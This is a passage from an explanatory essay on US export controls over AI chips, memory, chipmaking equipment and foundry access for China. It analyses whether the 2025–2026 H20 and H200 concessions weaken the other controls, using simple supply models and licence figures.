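# How loosening one AI chip export control affects the others: memory, chipmaking equipment and foundry access

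## The controls and the supply chain they act on

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. Separate sets of rules cover four parts of the supply chain: the finished processors, the memory that sits beside them, the machines that make both, and the foreign factories that might take orders from Chinese designers. In 2025 and 2026 Washington loosened the processor rules for two Nvidia products, the H20 and the H200, and a dispute followed over whether this weakens the other controls.

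### How an AI accelerator is made

An AI accelerator, commonly called an AI chip, contains several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the calculations. It is about the size of a large postage stamp and carries tens of billions of transistors. Nvidia and AMD design these dies but own no factories, so they send the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies.

The foundry builds the circuits up on a silicon wafer in many passes. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer, deposition tools lay down thin films, etching tools cut away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, and measuring instruments check the result. The foundry then cuts the wafer into dies. ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron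 of Japan supply much of the other chipmaking equipment, which official texts call semiconductor manufacturing equipment. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, TSMC of Taiwan makes the logic wafers for all four leading American designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

Memory comes from different factories. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory dies, joined by metal connections that run vertically through holes in the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. HBM matters because a fast logic die is of little use if data reaches it slowly. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a data centre may hold 100,000 accelerators costing tens of thousands of dollars each, and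 no operator can afford to have them idle while they wait for memory.

The last step, packaging, joins the logic die to the HBM stacks. In TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process, they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. This makes the connections between them shorter and denser than ordinary packaging allows. After testing, the package is a finished accelerator. Nvidia's H200 contains 141 gigabytes of HBM, and the newer B300 contains 288.

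Any of these inputs can be the binding constraint, meaning the one whose shortage limits how many chips can be made. Epoch AI found that packaging held back production from late 2024 to early 2025. HBM became the constraint during 2025, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Logic wafers limited production less, since the four American designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge capacity and could outbid phone and computer makers for more. Spending has shifted with the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of these companies' chips in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while logic dies stayed near 13%. Those figures describe firms with full access to TSMC, and a Chinese designer's scarcest input may well be different.

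China has its own supply chain, with Huawei as the main designer of accelerators (the Ascend series) and SMIC as the main foundry. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes 7-nanometre chips, a generation leading foundries passed years ago, by running wafers repeatedly through older deep ultraviolet machines, a technique called multipatterning. In December 2024, CSIS reported that Huawei depended on imported HBM, chiefly from Samsung. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month, just as new American restrictions arrived.

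### The legal vocabulary

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of goods, software and technology, most of them defined by technical thresholds. A company needs a licence to send a listed item to a restricted destination, and its chance of getting one depends a good deal on how officials review the application. They start from refusal under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review means they judge each application against conditions and may approve or refuse it. BIS can move an item between the two kinds of review without taking it off the list, so a product can remain controlled even as BIS starts granting licences for it.

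Other restrictions apply to particular buyers. The Entity List names foreign organisations, and exporting to them requires a licence, which BIS usually refuses. An organisation can be listed if there is reasonable cause to believe that it acts, or may come to act, against American national security or foreign policy interests, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). A committee of the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, adds names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change one. The list covers only the organisations and subsidiaries it names, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) counts among the gaps in the system.

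Most of the important factories in this supply chain are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe, where US export law would not ordinarily apply. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the first Trump administration used it to stop TSMC from making chips designed by Huawei, on the grounds that TSMC's production lines relied on American machines. There are now several such rules, each covering a particular combination of goods, destinations, buyers and uses.

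### Four layers of control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) launched the controls on 7 October 2022 with the press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), which gave their purpose as limiting China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture" certain high-end chips. A ban on chip sales alone would achieve little if China could import the machines to make its own. CSIS identifies a further aim, which was to keep sales of less advanced technology open so that American companies would lose less revenue.

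The control on finished chips rests on a measure called total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The formula includes a factor of two because each step is counted as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A chip that performs 500 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 500 × 16, or 16,000. If a chip handles several number formats, its highest score counts.

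In October 2022 BIS required a licence for sales to China of any chip that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and at least 600 gigabytes a second of bandwidth for exchanging data with other chips. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the bandwidth condition, so these chips needed a licence too. The requirement now applies to any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. A lower tier of thresholds covers some weaker chips. The same revision extended the licence requirement to more countries from which chips might be re-exported to China.

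Nvidia redesigned its chips again and announced the H20 in November 2023. The H20 has fewer processing cores than the H100 and fell below the new limits, but it kept fast HBM3 memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the thresholds allowed this because they measure a chip's computing power, not the amount or speed of its memory.

HBM by itself stayed largely open to Chinese buyers until 2 December 2024. The rule that restricted it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), gives the reason directly: China's own advanced accelerators rely on imported HBM, and BIS wanted to slow the effort to produce them. The threshold is a memory bandwidth density above 2, which means the bandwidth of a stack in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. Dividing by area prevents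 a chip designer from getting round the limit with a larger number of small stacks. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded it. Applications to supply Chinese companies face a presumption of denial, and the foreign direct product rule brings Samsung and SK Hynix under the same restriction as Micron. A narrow exception lets American and allied companies send stacks with a density below 3.3 to packaging sites in China, provided that they keep count of every unit. (CSIS gives 3.3 as the threshold of the whole control; in the legal text it is only the ceiling of this exception.)

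The memory threshold in this control applies only to HBM as a separate product. Once a packaging plant has joined the stacks to a processor, the rules for finished chips determine whether the whole package may be exported. BIS considered those rules sufficient for packaged HBM.

For chipmaking equipment, the 2022 rules set thresholds for the factory as well as for the machine. An exporter needs a licence to supply a plant in China that makes any of the following:

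- logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors;
- DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and the raw material of HBM, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- flash storage chips with 128 layers or more.

Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while those for plants owned by multinational companies received case-by-case review. American citizens and companies also need a licence to support production at some of these plants. According to CSIS, the controls divide machines into two groups. Machines useful only for advanced chips need a licence for any export to China. Machines used in both old and new processes are restricted only for particular uses or buyers, because a blanket ban would also have cut off the trade in equipment for older chips.

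BIS expanded the list of controlled machines in October 2023 and again in December 2024. The second round added equipment used in multipatterning and tools for etching the vertical holes in HBM stacks, which restricted the making of HBM as well as its purchase. It also extended the foreign direct product rule, so a machine built abroad can now fall under American control because it contains a chip made with American tools. BIS tells exporters to treat any chip in a machine as a warning sign that the machine meets this condition. Thirty-three countries, including Japan and most members of the European Union, are exempt from parts of these controls, but South Korea and Taiwan are not.

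A Chinese company could still design its own accelerator and have a foreign foundry make the logic die. The 2020 measure against Huawei covered one customer, but in October 2022 BIS generalised it, so a foreign foundry that uses American technology needs a licence to supply China with any chip above the performance thresholds. But a foundry may not know what it is making. A designer can understate a chip's performance, contracts may keep the foundry from studying the design file, and a die that looks harmless at the foundry can end up in a far more powerful package assembled elsewhere.

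The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to deal with that in two steps. In October 2023 it put 13 Chinese developers of advanced chips on the Entity List and told foundries to investigate any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) then acknowledged that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold, and reversed the burden of proof. Since January 2025 foundries and packaging companies have needed a licence to export certain advanced logic chips anywhere in the world unless an approved or authorised designer vouches that the chip is below the limit, the foundry packages the chip itself outside China and other restricted countries and verifies the transistor count, or an approved packaging company verifies the count. BIS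 added 16 more organisations to the Entity List at the same time, including the chip designer Sophgo.

### The concessions on the H20 and the H200

The loosening began with Nvidia's H20 chip. The US banned its export to China in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July, according to Butler in *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China*. The ban took the form of a new requirement that Nvidia apply for a licence. In August, BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service.

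On 8 December 2025, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra, President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for 25%. This was a larger step than allowing the H20, because Nvidia had weakened that chip for China but sells the H200 to American customers. By Butler's account, the H200 has roughly six times the H20's performance. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, when the H20 was the best chip on offer to China, the most powerful Nvidia chip available in the United States had 23.6 times its TPP. With the H200, the ratio falls to 3.54, the same as under the original 2022 rules.

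The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into law on 15 January 2026. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions on volume, testing and customers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that sales on these terms would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The presumption of denial still applies to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, to shipments that start outside the United States, and to Chinese companies that want the chips for use in third countries. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government collects its 25% as an import tariff when they enter the country.

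Deliveries did not start until August 2026 and had stopped by 17 November. That day, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October but was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing had by then restricted imports of the H200.

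All of these decisions concern finished chips. The January 2026 rule changes the review policy for complete accelerators. It does not change the presumption of denial for separate HBM stacks, which is in another paragraph of the regulations, the thresholds for chipmaking equipment, or the checks that foundries must carry out. The claim examined here is that by selling finished accelerators, the United States still weakens its controls on memory, equipment and foundry access. This could happen physically, because a finished accelerator contains memory, or commercially, because American sales affect what Chinese firms buy and build. It could also happen in negotiations, if Beijing or allied governments treat one concession as grounds for demanding the next, or within the licensing system, if exceptions made for one product become the pattern for others.

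## What it means for one control to undermine another

Critics often say that the chip sales "undermine" something, but they use the word for several different complaints. Moolenaar (2025), who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that giving China potentially millions of chips beyond its own capabilities "will undermine" American dominance in AI. His complaint is about the goal of the whole policy. The claim that H200 sales undermine the memory control is narrower. It means that the sales have weakened a second control, which has its own rule and its own purpose.

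Lawyers have met the same problem in slippery slope arguments. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, uses the term for any case in which one decision ends up "materially increasing the probability" that other people will make a further decision one opposes. The two decisions need not be similar, and even if a principled line separates them, other people may not draw the line there. So the legal difference between a finished accelerator and a separate HBM stack does not by itself rule out that loosening the control on one will make officials more likely to loosen the control on the other. Volokh's definition covers only decisions, but a control can also fail without any decision by the officials in charge of it.

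### Four different claims

Suppose BIS keeps refusing licences for HBM stacks, but Chinese companies get the memory inside the H200s they buy. The memory control has then lost some of its effect, although its text is unchanged. This is what it means to claim that a concession defeats another control's purpose. Testing this claim requires counting chips and memory, and the regulations are of little help.

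A concession can also cause officials to relax another control. Beijing might argue that a government willing to sell the whole accelerator has no good reason to withhold the memory, or a toolmaker might ask for the same treatment as Nvidia. The evidence for this claim is found in negotiations and licensing decisions. Both claims describe a cascade, in which loosening one control weakens another, but they work differently. *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, by Lewis and Petit, makes a similar distinction for water and power systems. A pumping station depends physically on the substation that powers it, whereas a "logical" dependency arises through the decisions of the people who manage the two systems.

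The third claim is that several controls loosen together because something else, such as a trade truce, moved all of them. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) describes two likely examples. In November 2025, as part of trade talks with China, BIS suspended for one year its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended the Entity List to the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed firms. BIS had also considered listing CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, and seems to have shelved the idea for similar diplomatic reasons. The H200 announcement came in December, so it cannot have caused the November suspension. The H20 sales did come earlier, but the talks could account for all of these decisions. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, Lutnick suggested that the administration had given up the H20 ban in return for rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott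 Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such exchange.

A control can erode even if no other control is loosened. For example, Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the October 2023 thresholds. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast episode from August 2025, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND described this as the usual pattern, in which officials draw lines and "new chips get created right below those lines". The memory control was weak from the start because BIS left a month between announcing it and enforcing it. Chinese buyers stockpiled memory during that month, well before anyone in Washington proposed to sell them the H200.

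Engineers who study blackouts also make most of these distinctions. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) separates cascading failures, in which a failure in one system disables part of another, from common-cause failures, in which one event disrupts both. In Rome in 2004, a broken pipe flooded a telecommunications node, and the failure cascaded to an airport, banks and post offices. If a storm had struck both the node and the airport, their failures would have had a common cause. The paper also cites statistics showing that cascades are more frequent than people expected but seldom reach systems four or five steps away. Export licensing works differently from physical infrastructure, so these statistics prove nothing about export controls. Still, a prediction that H20 sales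 will eventually lead to EUV machines in Shanghai depends on a long chain of events, and each link needs evidence.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the H200 carries restricted memory into China, the remedy is to limit H200 sales. If a trade truce is loosening all the controls, refusing Nvidia a licence will not protect the equipment controls, which will still be open to negotiation. If a threshold is badly set, BIS has to change it whatever happens to the other rules.

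### A model of Chinese supply

The physical side of the question is simple enough to put into two lines of arithmetic:

Chinese supply = domestic chips + imported chips

Domestic chips = yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Yield here is the share of assembled packages that work. Taking the smaller of the two quantities makes the scarcer input the binding constraint.

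All the quantities that follow are invented. Let China have 2 million logic dies, with two in each chip, and 4 million HBM stacks, with eight in each chip. The dies would be enough for 1 million chips and the stacks for only 500,000, so memory binds. At a yield of 0.7, China makes 0.7 × 500,000, or 350,000 working chips. (The proportions are realistic even though the totals are not. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies and eight stacks, and Grunewald and Akula assume the same 70% yield in their own estimate of Chinese output.)

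If Washington relaxes the memory control and 2 million more stacks reach China, there is enough memory for 750,000 chips, and output rises by 175,000 to 525,000. If it relaxes the equipment control instead and China uses the new machines to make another million logic dies, output stays at 350,000 because there is no memory for the extra dies. Machines for making HBM would raise output, since they would add to the number of stacks.

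It would be wrong to conclude that the equipment control is useless. Its value depends on how much memory China has:

| Domestic output | 4 million stacks | 8 million stacks | 12 million stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million logic dies | 350,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| 3 million logic dies | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1,050,000 |

With 2 million dies, raising the supply of memory from 4 million to 12 million stacks adds 350,000 chips, and the last 4 million stacks go unused. With 3 million dies, the same increase in memory adds 700,000 chips. Relaxing both controls therefore adds more chips than the sum of relaxing each alone, because the extra dies add nothing without more memory. Stergiopoulos and colleagues call the corresponding case in infrastructure an escalating failure, in which one disruption makes an independent disruption elsewhere worse. The table also shows that a concession on memory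 can make the equipment control more important than before, because logic dies limit production once stacks are plentiful.

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues described China's actual position in much the same terms. They expected Huawei to have plenty of logic dies and too little memory. They forecast that it would make about 300,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, but more than 5 million if there were enough memory for every advanced logic die China could produce. They also noted that Beijing had used trade talks to seek looser controls on HBM and related tools, but not lithography machines or more access to TSMC, as the model would predict for a country short of memory.

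### Adding imported chips

In the starting case, China makes 350,000 chips and the memory control keeps out 2 million stacks. Without that control China would make 525,000 chips, so the control prevents 175,000. If Washington then approves the sale of 500,000 finished accelerators, China's total supply rises to 850,000. Without the memory control it would be 1,025,000, so the control still prevents 175,000 chips.

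The memory control reduced China's total chip supply by a third before the imports and reduces it by 17% after them, although it still prevents as much production as before. Someone who says that the sales "undermined" the memory control may mean this loss of relative importance, which is real.

The result is different if something other than chip supply limits how much computing China can do, such as electricity or how many accelerators companies want at a given price. Suppose China can use at most 900,000 chips. With 500,000 imports and the memory control in force, it has 850,000 and uses them all. Without the memory control, it would have 1,025,000 but could still use only 900,000, so the control reduces use by 50,000 chips. With 550,000 or more imports, China reaches the cap even under the memory control, which then has no effect on the total. This is the only case in the model where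 selling finished chips makes the memory control completely ineffective.

A small, local example of such a cap appeared in August 2026, when the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's American-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, most would have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the power to run them. Hong Kong's electricity shortage is weak evidence about the mainland, though, and the import term in the model was tiny for most of 2026 anyway, because the model counts chips only once they are delivered. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the January rule could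 have permitted up to one million chips. In mid-July, however, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that very few had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

### Two aims, two verdicts

Whether 500,000 imported accelerators damage the policy depends on what the controls are for. One aim is to limit China's total computing power. In a September 2022 speech quoted in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the United States should seek "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. By that standard, a chip's source makes no difference. The sale in the example adds 500,000 chips, nearly three times as many as the memory control prevents, so the policy as a whole limits China less than it did before. But that loss comes from Washington's loosening of the control on finished chips,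 and the memory control still works.

The other aim is to limit Chinese chipmakers. Before the 2022 controls, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argued that the United States and its allies should keep China dependent on imported advanced chips while holding on to the equipment and design software that Chinese factories need. By this standard the imports do no direct harm, because the memory control still keeps domestic output at 350,000. Chip sales and a strict memory control can even be part of the same plan. Grunewald and Akula, who want tighter controls on HBM, accept that the H200 decision was partly meant to counter Huawei, and conclude that such a strategy needs strong memory controls. Rhodium Group made the corresponding point about equipment in July 2025. An administration that wants Chinese developers to keep buying Nvidia's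 chips has good reason to stop SMIC from making better ones, and so does Nvidia.

Heim said on ChinaTalk that he opposed selling the H20 because it would add to the computing power China had available over the next few years. He thought HBM was more valuable to Beijing, since it would let Huawei improve its own accelerators, and said that if he were running China he would ask for the memory first. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, added on the same programme that cutting off trade at one level of the supply chain benefits companies at the next. Refusing to sell lithography machines costs ASML money but protects TSMC from Chinese competition. Nvidia earns money by selling processors to China, but those sales give American AI companies stronger Chinese rivals.

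CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* described the original October 2022 rules as four interlocking elements that had to be understood together, because they restricted both finished chips and the means of making them. The United States therefore did not have to choose between limiting China's supply of chips and limiting its ability to make them. Selling the chips while withholding the means of making them can fairly be called coherent if the priority is to limit China's chipmaking, or self-defeating if the priority is to limit its chip supply.

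### Where the model fails

The model counts all chips as if they were alike. Epoch AI avoids this by converting each chip into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, using the TPP measure from the export rules. Its median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Accounting for quality can considerably change the assessment of a sale. If each imported chip in the worked example did the work of two domestic ones, 500,000 imports would count as a million, and the memory control's share of the total would fall from 17% to about 11%. No single conversion rate suits every use. According to Heim, the H20 has only about a seventh of the H100's computing power but faster memory than either the H100 or the Ascend 910C, so its value depends on whether the buyer is training models or running them.

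A second difficulty is that the formula assumes a fixed number of HBM stacks per chip, but designers can use other memory. Huawei built one version of its newest accelerator, the Ascend 950PR, with what was probably a slower and more plentiful kind. Patel and colleagues had dismissed that option as unsuitable for leading language models. They expected Chinese-made HBM to support between 250,000 and 300,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026, and Epoch AI later put the figure at about 240,000. Yet Epoch AI's total for the year is about six times that, because it adds 750,000 of the 950PR as well as chips built with stockpiled and smuggled HBM. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei intends it for processing users' prompts, a stage of running a model where bandwidth matters less. So a memory control can reduce the quality of Chinese chips while reducing their number much less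 than the formula implies.

Stockpiles delay the effects of changes in export controls. While Huawei could draw on foreign HBM bought before the December 2024 rule took effect, the rule did little to limit its production, and a study of 2025 output alone would have made the control look weak. Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out during 2026. Equipment controls have a similar lag. Grunewald and Akula report an analysis in which CXMT already owns enough machines to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, so a concession or a new restriction on those tools might take a year or more to affect the number of chips produced.

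Chinese factories also improve with practice, which can change which input limits chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can obtain from Chinese producers in 2026, falling to 11 times as much by 2028. Over the same two years, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times, partly because SMIC lacks the machines to pack transistors as densely as TSMC. An equipment control that adds nothing in the static example could then become the more important one. Imports may also affect domestic supply, by taking customers from Huawei or by giving Chinese developers time until Huawei's chips improve. The formula leaves this out because it only adds imports and domestic supply together.

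### The test: what would have happened otherwise?

This arithmetic cannot show whether a concession causes officials to relax another control. To test that claim, and the physical claims as well, it is useful to ask what would have happened to the second control without the concession. If BIS would have loosened its memory rules at the same time and to the same extent without any H20 or H200 sales, then the sales did not undermine those rules, even if they came first.

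Analysts already use counterfactuals to assess export controls. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* asks what would have happened if the first Trump administration had not blocked sales of advanced equipment such as EUV machines, and suggests that Chinese chipmakers might now be at or near parity with the world's leaders. There is a mechanism to support this, since SMIC has remained at the 7-nanometre generation without those machines. The conclusion is still a judgement, and CSIS says only that parity is "possible". Political counterfactuals are harder to assess. Volokh warns that once a law has passed, people readily assume that powerful forces made it inevitable, and so overlook an earlier decision that made the difference. With export controls, it is at least as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a chip sale caused the relaxation that followed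 it.

If officials had drafted the relaxation before the chip sale, the sale probably did not cause it. A negotiator who cites the H200 when asking for HBM provides direct support for a causal link, although negotiators use whatever arguments they have. A truce is the likelier explanation if Washington also loosened controls unrelated to AI chips in the same month.

CXMT shows how the test works. In May 2025, when the H20 ban was still in force, there were reports that BIS might put the company on the Entity List. BIS allowed the H20 that summer and, by early 2026, had not listed CXMT. This sequence doesn't show that allowing the H20 affected how BIS treated CXMT. It is consistent with a cascade, but the trade talks explain it at least as well, because an administration that wanted a truce with Beijing would have had the same reason to leave CXMT alone if it had kept the H20 ban.

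By the same test, a concession can also leave the second control tighter than it would otherwise have been. An administration that defends H200 sales as a way to take customers from Huawei has a new reason to deny Huawei memory and chipmaking equipment. Members of Congress who dislike the sales may press for stricter rules elsewhere to make up for them.

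## Memory that arrives inside finished chips

The most direct link between the chip sales and the memory control is that the chips contain HBM, so selling them exports that memory without any further decision in Washington. Each H200 comes with six stacks of HBM mounted beside the processor. If SK Hynix applied to sell the same buyer those six stacks on their own, BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

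### What the December 2024 rule covers

The legal test, a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, sets a low bar. Huawei's Ascend 910C gets about 400 gigabytes a second from each of its eight stacks, and a stack of that generation covers roughly 110 square millimetres:

400 ÷ 110 ≈ 3.6

A stack in an H200 delivers about 800 gigabytes a second from a slightly larger area and scores between 6 and 7.

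The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded from the test any package that combines HBM with a logic chip, provided that the package's dominant function is processing. It kept the control on HBM attached to a logic chip that only connects the memory to other parts. Without this provision, the control would cover almost no HBM, since every HBM stack has a small logic die of this kind at its base.

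A package with a real processor in it falls under the rules for finished chips, which in 2024 did not cover memory. Heim said on ChinaTalk that Nvidia's H20 "maxed out the specifications that are not controlled". Nvidia could keep selling it to China without a licence for four months after the HBM rule took effect. By August 2025 there were rumours of an H20E with the same computing power but newer memory that could deliver five terabytes a second or more.

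BIS has since paid more attention to packaged memory. When it stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth. The January 2026 rule caps the memory bandwidth of a licensed chip at 6,500 gigabytes a second, about twice that of the 910C Huawei was selling when the rule came out.

### What the memory does for a buyer

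Bandwidth matters most while a language model is writing its answer. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters out of memory. With a single user, and a model that uses all its parameters for every token, this sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters

If a model's parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H200, which reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, can produce at most 4,800 ÷ 70, or about 69, tokens a second for one user. Operators can produce more tokens in total by serving many users with each reading of the parameters, but a chip with more bandwidth still has an advantage in generating tokens.

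| Chip | Memory (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Limit for a 70-gigabyte model (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 96 | 4.0 | 57 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 69 |
| AMD MI325X | 256 | 6.0 | 86 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 | 3.2 | 46 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 | 1.6 | 23 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 | 4.0 | 57 |

Huawei announced the figures for the two Ascend 950 chips in September 2025. The 950PR is for processing prompts, and Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the end of 2026. By those figures, the 950DT matches Nvidia's H20, which was announced in 2023, but falls short of the H200.

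Heim argued that the H20 had become more useful since its release, because newer models generate long reasoning before answering and so produce many more tokens. The H200 has become more useful for the same reason, and it also has far more computing power than the H20. A Chinese company that buys an H200 gets better memory than a 910C has.

### Counting the stacks

BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, out of 3.4 million requested, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). How much restricted memory those approvals cover depends on the mix of chips, because Nvidia's H20 and H200 carry six memory stacks each and AMD's MI325X carries eight.

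Some of the mix is known. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 272,000 Nvidia chips, for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and BYD. It also lists at least 225,000 AMD chips, for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and for the ride-hailing company DiDi. If all the rest came from Nvidia, the sum is

(225,000 × 8) + (654,000 × 6) ≈ 5.7 million stacks

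and if all the rest came from AMD, it is

(272,000 × 6) + (607,000 × 8) ≈ 6.5 million stacks.

These are stacks on paper. The government's tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped".

Actual deliveries were much smaller. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia was offering the H200 to Chinese customers at about $27,000 each. At that price, the $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October 2026 corresponds to about 89,000 chips, which contain about 530,000 memory stacks. The price is the least certain part of this estimate, because memory became more expensive during 2026 and the revenue may include boards and other parts. The estimate would be 360,000 stacks at $40,000 a chip and 720,000 at $20,000.

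| Source of memory | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Foreign HBM that Chinese buyers acquired, mostly before the end of 2024 | 13 million |
| Inside all the chips licensed by May 2026, if delivered | 5.7 to 6.5 million |
| Inside the H200-family chips sold from August to October 2026 | about 0.5 million |
| Chinese production in 2026, forecast by Patel and colleagues | about 2 million |
| Chinese production in 2026, forecast by Grunewald and Akula | about 7 million |

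Total bandwidth is a fairer comparison than the number of stacks, because each stack in an H200 has about twice the bandwidth of one in a 910C. One H200 has as much bandwidth as one and a half 910Cs, so the chips sold in that quarter had the bandwidth of about 133,000 910Cs. If all the licensed Nvidia chips were H200s and all the AMD chips were MI325Xs, the full 879,000 would have the bandwidth of 1.4 to 1.5 million 910Cs. For a company that only wants to run models, the licences were therefore a very large offer of memory. By mid-November 2026, Nvidia had delivered a small part of it and had stopped shipping.

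### The stockpile

The figure of 13 million stacks in the table comes from Patel and colleagues, who traced 11.4 million to direct sales by Samsung and the rest to other suppliers and routes. Grunewald and Akula attribute nearly the same total to Samsung alone, but Patel and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown. The 13 million include 7 million that Samsung shipped in December 2024, before companies had to comply with the HBM provisions on the 31st. American officials had signalled for nine months that a restriction was coming.

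It is common to read that the stockpile is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. That figure is simply 13 million divided by eight, and it counts packages assembled, not packages that work. Grunewald and Akula repeat it, although elsewhere in the same article they assume that only 70% of assembled chips function. On that assumption the stockpile would yield about 1.1 million:

0.7 × 13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.1 million

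The same correction explains why the stockpile would not last. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2025 output of 910Cs at 653,000. At a 70% yield, those chips alone would have used about 7.5 million stacks.

So far, China has obtained more memory because of the memory control's delayed compliance date than through sales of the H200. The delay in December 2024 let Chinese buyers get about 13 times as many memory stacks as the H200s delivered in autumn 2026 contained, and those stacks were loose, so Huawei could use them. For companies that run models, at least, the H200 would matter more if all the chips allowed under the existing licences were delivered, since they would provide more usable bandwidth than Huawei could get from the entire stockpile at that yield.

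### China's own memory

Forecasts of Chinese HBM production differ by more than a factor of three, and part of the confusion is a matter of units. Grunewald and Akula's best guess for 2026 is about 7 million "dies", enough for roughly 600,000 AI chips at eight stacks a chip and a 70% yield. Their arithmetic works only if the dies are stacks:

0.7 × 7 million ÷ 8 = 612,500

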